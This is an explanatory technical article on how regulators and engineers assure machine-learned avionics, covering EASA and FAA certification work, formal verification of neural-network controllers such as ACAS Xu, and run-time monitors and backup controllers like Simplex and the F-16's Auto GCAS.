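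### Drift after certification

All these bounds concern the conditions that produced the test data. If service conditions differ, the error rate can change by as much as the difference between the two:

$$|R_{\text{service}} - R_{\text{test}}| \le d$$

Here $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probability of any set of inputs in testing and its probability in service. Suppose airlines begin flying new routes, and one service input in 100 is now of a kind absent from the test data. The error rate could then rise from 0.1 percent to 1.1 percent, and no number of extra samples from the old conditions would reveal the increase.

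A second kind of drift invalidates even this bound. If an airline fits new wingtips that reduce drag, the best cruising altitude may change for the same weight, temperature and wind. The inputs look the same as in testing, but some of the network's learned answers are now wrong. Monitoring for unusual inputs will miss this, so the operator also has to compare the recommendations with actual fuel consumption.

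EASA therefore wants applicants to explain how they will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment. Software can easily reject a single value outside the declared domain, such as a weight of 90 tonnes. It is harder to detect a combination of weight, temperature and wind that is absent from the data when each value is within range, which is one reason for adding run-time monitors.

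### EASA's levels and rulemaking

EASA sorts AI applications by how they share work with people. EASA described four levels to the Asia-Pacific regulators:

| AI level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, without direct interaction with the user or a link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person take in information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Takes automatic decisions or actions in cooperation with a person, who oversees it |
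| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

These levels are separate from development assurance levels, which depend on the harm a failure could cause. A Level 1 system that gives a pilot bad advice close to the ground could do more harm than a Level 3 system that sorts maintenance records.

EASA's 2024 concept paper gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2. It is not binding by itself, but EASA can apply it to a project through special conditions. EASA initially accepts only networks trained by offline supervised learning, and it accepts none at assurance levels A or B. A developer can't lower a network's assurance level just by making it a small part of a larger system.

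EASA is still preparing the binding rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal will apply these standards to individual parts of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, dates this phase of the work from 2024 to 2027.

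EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules) and Level 3. At Level 3, the responsible person may be in a different place from the aircraft, or nobody may be supervising. This is the last concept paper planned under EASA's current roadmap.

The rules also have to fit the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the kind of system. Those dates matter less for aircraft than for most products, because the Act applies to aircraft through EU aviation rules.

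EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific regulators offers no reduction in assurance for AI systems that may prevent more accidents than they cause, and states that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". EASA does acknowledge that some applications bring a "demonstrable safety benefit", including improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. It expects more evidence when the risk is higher or when people rely more heavily on the system.

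### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. An applicant proposes a specific function, then works with the FAA to settle any new certification questions in a document called an issue paper. Since its 2024 roadmap, the FAA has set out in meetings with industry what it wants to know about a trained network. This includes the network's precision, its expected error and the confidence in that figure, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, whether the data cover all valid inputs, and how the network behaves inside and outside its domain. Applicants would write requirements for each of these and show that the deployed system meets them.

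Much of this overlaps with EASA's objectives, but manufacturers worry about having to certify the same network twice. In June 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed that their leaders would regularly review certification routes and flight-deck automation, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026).

A shared standard would help more, as DO-178C did for software. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been working on one, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft first issue goes no higher than assurance level C and omits information security and human factors. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

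The standard, ED-324, is late. After the first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A report on what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. EASA had already worried that the standard might come too late to support its own rulemaking.

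### Approvals so far

Embraer's runway-overrun warning system is the clearest case of an approved learned function on an airliner. During landing, it keeps recalculating whether the aircraft can stop on the remaining runway and warns the crew if it probably can't. Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, announced a special condition for the system in December 2025. The system uses simple, frozen feedforward neural networks, which Embraer chose because they run quickly and use little memory. The networks issue warnings but can't move the controls.

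In July 2026 EASA approved Embraer's runway-overrun system for the E-Jet E2 family, after ANAC had certified it. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) lists its inputs as speed, weight, flap setting, braking capability and runway condition. This is very probably the system that ANAC described, although neither that article nor AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions neural networks. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois had also named runway-overrun warnings as a likely first AI application for EASA. ANAC's announcement gives no assurance level, but the level was C or lower if EASA applied its usual limit.

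The function is a good choice for a cautious start. If the network misses a dangerous landing, the crew is in roughly the same position as without the system, unless pilots have come to depend on the warnings. A false warning leads to an unnecessary second approach. The function's domain also has only a few measurable variables, so the developer can cover it far more thoroughly than the space of all possible camera images.

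| Learned function | Status | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Embraer runway-overrun warning | Approved by ANAC and, very probably, EASA | Not announced |
| Collins cruise-level recommendation | FAA has agreed how Collins can show compliance | D |
| Daedalean traffic detection | Application made in 2021 | C planned |
| Runway sign classifier | Research only | C intended |

For the cruise-level function, Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its domain, the data and the training. The FAA accepted this kind of evidence in an approved issue paper that covers several equipment standards. The paper establishes how to demonstrate compliance but does not approve a product. Level D was enough because the pilot decides whether to follow each recommendation.

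Daedalean's experience shows how long the process can take. The company planned to certify its traffic detector at level C in 2023 and to reach level B in 2024 with a network that controlled the aircraft directly in an emergency landing. Warwick later reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected approval of the traffic detector by early 2025. The planned level B system would exceed EASA's current limit however well it performed.

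Redundancy may allow certification above level D. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) starts with an airport sign recognition system designed for level D and aims for level C by using two dissimilar networks. The benefit depends on how often both networks fail on the same image.

### Does a good process bound behaviour?

The FAA's basic objection to the draft standard is that it focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the network they deliver. A developer could document the data perfectly, follow every step of the W-shaped development process and still produce a network that behaves dangerously on some untested input.

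Evidence from training supports this objection. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. The classifiers scored almost equally well on ordinary test images but differed much more on distorted ones. Networks with the same development records and nearly the same test score can therefore behave differently in conditions the test did not cover.

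Like the standard, DO-178C doesn't bound the failure rate of software, yet regulators have relied on it for airliners. This precedent is weak support for the standard by itself, because learning assurance has neither DO-178C's long service record nor its traceability from requirements to code.

A better reply is that learning assurance includes measurements of the finished network. LM-04 requires a bound on the network's errors, and the draft standard treats safety as a matter of performance against set thresholds. The committee also relies on restrictions around the process. Engineers must still analyse how each failure would affect the aircraft, and they can't use the standard if that analysis calls for level A or B.

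The level C ceiling is roughly where measurement stops being practical. Showing the level C rate of one failure in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 failure-free hours, and level B would take 30 million. A developer could simulate 300,000 hours for a function as simple as cruise-level advice. For a simple function at level C, a developer can therefore answer the FAA's objection with test results, as long as the simulated conditions match those in service. At levels A and B, the developer would need evidence about inputs that haven't been sampled, such as a mathematical proof that covers a whole region of the domain.

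## Proving properties of neural network controllers

Neural network verification can provide some of the evidence that assurance levels A and B require, by treating the trained network as a formula and proving a statement of this form:

$$\text{for every } x \in X, \quad f(x) \text{ satisfies } P$$

Here $f$ is the frozen network, $X$ is a set of inputs, and $P$ is a property of the output, such as never commanding a climb of more than 1,000 feet per minute. If the property is false, the proof attempt usually ends in a counterexample, an input that makes the network violate it.

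### A proof by hand

Most of this work concerns networks whose neurons use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, instead of an S-shaped curve. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with two such neurons and one input $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

The task is to prove that $y$ never exceeds 0.6. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5, so the method can show only that $y$ lies between −0.5 and 1, which doesn't prove the property. $y$ could reach 1 only if $x$ were 1 in the first neuron and no more than 0.5 in the second, but both neurons receive the same $x$.

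A better method keeps the exact expressions and splits the problem at 0.5, where the second neuron switches on. Below 0.5, $y = x$, which is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, $y = x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. The output stays between 0 and 0.5, which proves the property. The split alone is not enough, because interval arithmetic on the upper half still allows values up to 1.

### Constraint solving and bound propagation

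Constraint solving looks for a counterexample. The solver takes the network's equations, the limits on the input and the opposite of the property, here $y > 0.6$, and searches for values that satisfy all of them. If no such values exist, the property holds. In the example, the solver would try the second neuron switched off and then on, and reach a contradiction both times.

Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has $2^{300}$ possible on-off patterns, or about $10^{90}$. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Their solver avoids checking most of the patterns by letting some ReLU equations be temporarily violated and repairing them one at a time. It splits into separate on and off cases only for neurons that keep needing repair.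 Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

Bound propagation replaces each ReLU that might be on or off with straight lines above and below it. In the example, the line $\alpha(x - 0.5)$ never rises above the second neuron's output for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Since $y$ subtracts that output,

$$y \le x - \alpha(x - 0.5)$$

The bound is 1 with $\alpha = 0$, which is too loose to be useful, but 0.5 with $\alpha = 1$, which proves the property without any split. Verification programs search for good slopes by gradient steps, much as training searches for good weights. If the bound is still too loose, they split a neuron or the input range and try again on each part.

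### ACAS Xu

The founding example is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn. The original design stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which its developers worried would not fit in certified aircraft computers. They trained 45 networks, which together take up less than three megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs score the possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses among the networks based on its previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

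Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out bad advice in between. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these six:

| Situation and required output | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: good score for "clear of conflict" | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
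| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

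The other four properties each concerned a single network, and all held. The counterexample in the last row showed that the network differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

### From one network to two aircraft

All ten properties concern a single calculation by a single network, and they could all hold in a system that allows collisions. The property about an approaching intruder covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with each aircraft flying at more than 950 feet per second. If the two aircraft are at the same altitude, they will meet in less than a second. The strongest advisory turns the aircraft at 3 degrees per second, so even the right advice would come far too late to prevent a collision.

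To prove that aircraft stay apart, engineers must combine the networks with equations of motion. Closed-loop reachability does this in steps. It starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, bounds the commands the network could issue anywhere in that set, and calculates a new set that contains every possible position and speed one second later. It then repeats the process from the new set. The approximations accumulate, so the set can grow until it includes collisions that could never happen. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used reachability to verify two simplified systems modelled on early versions of the ACAS X family.

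Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 original networks over their whole range of speeds. They worked backwards from collisions, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of inputs, so a computer could run the networks on each one. Bak and Tran divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups and traced each back through every sequence of advisories that could have led to it. A trace that reached back to more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, would show that the networks could guide an aircraft from a safe distance into a collision.

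The search found collisions within a minute, and the aircraft also collided when Bak and Tran replayed these cases on the original networks without rounding. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Random simulation rarely finds these cases. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, only about one random encounter in 21 million ended in a collision.

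Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, in a proof that took 32 minutes. The proof applies to the networks only with the rounding step included, so the aircraft would have to use it too. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could pass through the 500-foot zone between checks, though Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets slightly would fix this.

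### Lyapunov functions for learned controllers

A Lyapunov function can prove that a controller is stable indefinitely, without tracing any paths. It is a function $V$ of the machine's state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step:

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{for } x \ne 0, \qquad V(x_{k+1}) < V(x_k)$$

Suppose a network controls altitude, and its command reduces an altitude error of $e$ feet by $N(e)$ feet each second. Let $V = e^2$. If a verifier proves that $N(e)$ is between 5 and 50 percent of $e$ for every error up to 1,000 feet, then each second the error shrinks by at least 5 percent and $V$ by almost 10 percent, so the aircraft approaches its target altitude from anywhere in that range. The verifier only has to prove a fact about one step, which network verifiers do well.

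For more complicated machines, engineers may not know a suitable $V$. They can train one alongside the controller, often as a second network, and penalise both at sampled states where $V$ fails to fall. A verifier then searches the whole region for other states where $V$ fails to fall. The engineers add any it finds to the training data and repeat the process until it finds none. The region is usually the set of states where $V$ is below some value $c$, because a machine that starts there cannot leave while $V$ keeps falling. Engineers often exclude a small area around the target, where $V$ is so close to zero that the check becomes too sensitive to small errors.

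Stability proofs for adaptive controllers use the same kind of function. Barrier functions are a related tool for showing that a machine never enters a forbidden state, and engineers have used them in flight monitors.

The check over a whole region is essential. Shen (2025), in *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, fitted a Lyapunov function $V$ to recorded altitudes from a Scandinavian Airlines flight that met severe turbulence in 2024. Shen's method lets $V$ rise at up to a constant rate and sets that rate high enough to cover every recorded point. Almost any function would pass such a test, so the result proves nothing about the autopilot. The method found no function for the incident itself, but Shen acknowledges that this does not show the aircraft was unstable.

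### The scale of current proofs

Researchers have compared their verification tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 individual checks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The best tools in both years ran bound propagation with branching on graphics processors.

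In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, including those Reluplex had failed to finish, with a limit of about two minutes per check. On the property that took Reluplex 110 hours, the French tool PyRAT needed less than three seconds per network, excluding start-up. In the table below, a check counts as settled if the tool either proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Problem set (2026) | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by the best tool |
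|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Camera-guided taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Large photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

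Each check in the last row covers only one photograph and small changes to it, in some cases to a single pixel, so the row is less impressive than it looks. The quadrotor checks cover a continuous region of flight conditions, and only two of the 13 tools finished them, even though the network is tiny. For traffic signs, all 36 settled checks produced counterexamples, so no tool proved that a network would keep reading a sign correctly.

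The difficulty of a proof depends more on how many inputs it must cover at once than on the number of weights, because each added input multiplies the combinations of values. Even a basic model of an aircraft's motion has 12 state variables. Branching tools avoid examining every combination, but proofs over whole regions of flight are still limited to small models.

### Assumptions behind a proof

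*Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues) reports the optimistic view that engineers can formally prove properties of a neural network if it is fairly simple, its inputs and outputs are restricted, and both the network and its requirements can be expressed mathematically. The altitude and collision-avoidance examples come close to meeting these conditions. Even then, the proof depends on assumptions that the verifier does not check.

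Engineers may prove the wrong property. In the ACAS Xu study, 35 networks violated a requirement, and the engineers then decided the requirement was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, which is acceptable when the intruder is far away. The best defence against this is to state requirements for the whole aircraft. "Never come within 500 feet of another aircraft" is short and few people would dispute it, whereas a rule about one network's scores takes expert judgement to get right. Failed proofs can also reveal bad requirements before an aircraft enters service, as happened here.

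Camera inputs are harder, because no formula defines the set of all images of a runway. Engineers can prove that the network's output stays the same when each pixel of a recorded image changes slightly, but fog or a wet surface changes an image far more. The taxiing problem in the 2026 competition uses a second network, trained to generate camera images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two values that represent other variation in the scene. Joining this network to the controller makes those four numbers the input in place of the image, and 59 of the 60 checks held. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and nobody can prove that these include everything a real camera will record. Engineers can instead assume that the camera system's position error stays below some limit, prove the controller safe under that assumption,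 and measure how often the error exceeds the limit, which gives only statistical evidence about the camera system.

Most proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, but aircraft computers round them. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic and could not guarantee its answers. A safety margin largely solves this problem. The output of the two-neuron network never exceeds 0.5, so rounding errors of one part in ten million cannot push it past 0.6. PyRAT can also allow for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor. Running the network on every rounded input, as Bak and Tran did, avoids the problem if engineers use the aircraft's own hardware and software.

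Bugs in the verifier are a more serious worry. In 2026 the organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one penalty and NeuralSAT had 94. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and had none. A wrong answer is penalised only if somebody can refute it. ACT, which had ten penalties elsewhere, returned "proved" on all 200 checks of one set of image networks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so it is unclear whether ACT was better or wrong. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. That program could be much simpler than the verifier, and so easier to assure.

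The aircraft model is the assumption most likely to fail in service. Bak and Tran's model has no wind, sensor noise or pilot delay, and the quadrotor problem replaces the real equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. Idealised models are still useful for finding faults, since a system that fails in perfect conditions is not fit for real ones. To prove safety, engineers can replace the model's exact values with ranges. In the altitude example, suppose the aircraft might respond anywhere from half to one and a half times as strongly as the model predicts. The error then shrinks by between 2.5 and 75 percent a second, so the proof still holds. The proof fails if ice or damage leaves the elevator with no effect. A proof completed on the ground cannot establish that the aircraft will stay within the assumed range, so another part of the system has to check that in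 flight.

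## Monitors and backup controllers around an unverified controller

In run-time assurance, an unverified controller flies the aircraft while a verified monitor checks its commands, and a verified backup controller takes over when a command would be dangerous. If this works, engineers can show that the aircraft is safe without proving anything about the unverified controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends run-time assurance for the risk that remains after testing and proof.

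### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It has four parts. The unverified (inner) controller normally flies the aircraft, and may be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot. The monitor compares the aircraft's state and the inner controller's commands with fixed safety limits. The switch passes the commands on while both are within the limits. Otherwise, it hands control to the backup controller, which is simple enough to verify.

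ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for complex functions. The 2017 version covered only unmanned aircraft. ASTM also allows for off-the-shelf functions not developed to aerospace standards, but it requires the run-time components to meet design assurance requirements, so the rigorous work moves from the inner controller to the parts around it. According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the learned component "may still contain surprises", but the architecture keeps them from affecting safety.

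A standard for the architecture does not determine how regulators will certify it. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on a three-year US research project, assessed run-time assurance among other methods and still concluded that certification processes need significant advances.

### The safe set

The monitor must act while the backup controller can still save the aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car going 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no backup controller can stop it in time.

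Suppose an aircraft must stay above some minimum altitude, or floor. It is $z$ metres above the floor and descending at $v$ metres per second. The backup controller levels off with an upward acceleration $a$, after a delay $\tau$ while the monitor reacts and the controls move. The aircraft loses $v\tau$ metres during the delay and another $v^2/2a$ while levelling off, so the handover must happen while

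$$z \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

An aircraft descending at 20 metres per second needs 60 metres to stop its descent, assuming a one-second delay and an upward acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, about half that of gravity. It needs 200 metres if it is descending at 40 metres per second.

The states that satisfy this inequality form the safe set. In general, the safe set contains every state from which the backup controller can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely. The backup manoeuvre must therefore end in a condition the machine can maintain, which in this example is level flight above the floor. A car can stop, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps clear of other spacecraft.

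Many times a second, the monitor predicts what state the aircraft will be in at the next check if it follows the inner controller's command. If that state is in the safe set, the switch passes the command. If not, the backup controller takes over, and it can keep the aircraft in the safe set because the aircraft is still inside it. An aircraft that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it, whatever the inner controller commands.

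Engineers may be unable to calculate the whole safe set in advance for a real aircraft with a dozen state variables. The aircraft's computer can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends safely. This is much easier, but errors in the measurements and the aircraft model matter more the longer the simulated manoeuvre lasts.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that checking each manoeuvre in flight can remove the need for a verified backup controller. If the backup controller's newest plan fails the check, the aircraft keeps following the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, although they sometimes issued unsafe commands.

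### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $b$ measures how far a machine is from the edge of its safe set, and limits how fast that margin may shrink. For a floor at 500 metres and an aircraft at altitude $H$, the function can be

$$b = H - 500, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} \ge -0.1\,b$$

The descent rate may not exceed 0.1 per second times the height above the floor. The aircraft may descend at up to 20 metres per second at 700 metres and up to 5 metres per second at 550 metres, but it may not descend at all at the 500-metre floor. An aircraft that starts at 700 metres and always descends as fast as the rule allows is 74 metres above the floor after 10 seconds and 27 metres above it after 20. It keeps getting closer but never reaches the floor. If a gust pushes it down to 480 metres, the rule requires it to climb at 2 metres per second or more.

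The simplest filter picks the permitted command closest to the one requested. At 550 metres, it leaves a requested descent of 3 metres per second unchanged and reduces a requested descent of 12 metres per second to 5.

Engineers also have to prove that the aircraft can always obey the rule. To slow down along the permitted limit, the aircraft needs an upward acceleration equal to its descent rate times 0.1 per second. At 20 metres per second, that is a gentle 2 metres per second squared. But at an altitude of 2,500 metres the rule would permit a descent rate of 200 metres per second, which would require an upward acceleration of about twice that of gravity. An aircraft that can count on only 5 metres per second squared must therefore also cap its descent rate at 50 metres per second.

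### Switching and blending

A switch intervenes later and more abruptly than a barrier function. In the floor example, the switch would let a descent of 20 metres per second continue to 560 metres and then pull up hard. The barrier function begins to slow the same descent at 700 metres and has reduced it to 6 metres per second by 560 metres.

A switch can also chatter. The backup controller raises the nose, the inner controller regains control and dives again, and the cycle repeats. This wears out the machinery and alarms anyone on board. Designers can prevent it by keeping the backup controller in control until a release condition holds, such as a clear path ahead.

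Blending is a third method, which mixes the two controllers' commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{inner}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta m}$$

Here $m$ is the aircraft's smallest safety margin during a simulated backup manoeuvre, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the backup controller's share $\lambda$ grows as the margin shrinks. Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is almost zero and the inner controller flies the aircraft. At the edge of the safe set, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup controller has full control, so the safety proof still holds.

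### Flight tests on an F-16

In September 2024 engineers tested a blending filter with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on VISTA, an F-16 modified for research into autonomous flight. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report fourteen test scenarios over five flights. They believe these were the first tests of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. The filter supervised a human pilot in all these tests, although AI software can also fly VISTA.

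The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary. Pilots tried to break each limit. Loads are given in g, which are multiples of the aircraft's normal weight.

| Limit | What the pilot tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick, requesting far more than 4 g | Commanded load stayed within the limits; measured load exceeded them by fractions of a g |
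| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor | Aircraft stayed between them, but bobbed up and down near the floor |
| Boundary of a closed area | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | Aircraft turned and flew along the boundary |
| Boundary, floor and load together | Tried repeatedly during a ten-minute test | Boundary and floor held; slight excess loads |

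Singletary and colleagues count all fourteen scenarios as successes. They attribute the small excess loads to the filter capping only the command, while the aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. A tighter cap would fix this. The bobbing occurred because the pilot kept pushing down while the filter pushed back. A more aggressive blend would reduce it but leave the pilot less control near the limit. The filter also began to act relatively far from the floor, which limited the pilot's access to some safe airspace.

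The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the aircraft model, which left out wind and changes in airspeed. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that develops safety filters for robots.

Fourteen successes are also weak statistical evidence. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of dangerous situations, a filter that failed in one out of five such situations would have about a 4 percent chance of passing all fourteen. A neural network might also be harder to supervise than these pilots, because it could reverse its commands faster than a pilot can and set off motions that the simplified model leaves out.

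### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on US Air Force F-16s since 2014, is a monitor and backup controller around a human pilot. It protects pilots who pass out in a hard turn or lose their sense of which way is up. The system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

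In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Before the automatic ground collision avoidance system entered service, the U.S. Air Force recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure on 103 test flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Before its introduction, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet, so it has already saved more people than forecast.

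AFRL also states that crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground cause three-quarters of F-16 deaths, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. The 98 percent is an estimate from past accidents, not a success rate measured in service. The tally of saves doesn't include crashes that the system failed to prevent.

The designers required the system first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the pilot, and third to prevent collisions. It must not activate during refuelling or landing, or when a sensor it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller safety buffers for low flying, or turn the system off.

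In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an automatic recovery would interfere with their flying. Engineers decided from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 400 knots in a 30-degree dive, an aircraft loses about 150 metres in that time. All the allowances for errors in the map, the navigation and the aircraft model have to fit within that distance.

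### Pilots' trust in Auto GCAS

Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and also found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to their trust. The pilots liked the recovery because it matched their training. They also liked two arrowheads on the cockpit display that move toward each other as a recovery approaches. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might trust the system too much and use the arrowheads to fly closer to the ground.

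The Air Force also followed the opinions of operational F-16 pilots for three years. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarised the results:

| Year | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10 percent |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20 percent |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high | About 34 percent |

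The activation rate seems to be the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery. In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, early errors made them uncertain, and some units flew with it switched off. The video of the student's rescue was the turning point. Pilots became more concerned about nuisance activations in the second year, but by the third year they understood the problem and engineers had a fix on the way.

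The effect of the rescues can't be separated in these results from the effects of better training and improvements to the system, because all three came in the same period. Still, Lyons notes that pilots began to find the system predictable only in the second year, as they learned more about it, although its recovery rule had been fixed from the start. The pilots were also judging a safety system that monitored their own flying, and passengers might feel differently about one that monitors a neural network.

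### The wrapper argument

Supporters of run-time assurance argue that a verified wrapper makes the nature of the inner controller irrelevant to safety:

1. The backup controller can keep the aircraft within its safety limits from any state in the safe set.
2. The monitor correctly detects every command that would take the aircraft out of the safe set.
3. The switch blocks every such command and hands over to the backup controller in time.
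4. None of this depends on how the inner controller works or whether it changes.
5. The aircraft is therefore safe with any inner controller, including one that rewrites itself.

The reasoning is valid because it restates the proof for the safe set. For blending, Singletary and colleagues' version of the proof requires only that the inner controller's commands change continuously with the aircraft's state, which holds for a typical frozen network. If the premises are true, developers can update the inner controller as often as they like without verifying the wrapper again.

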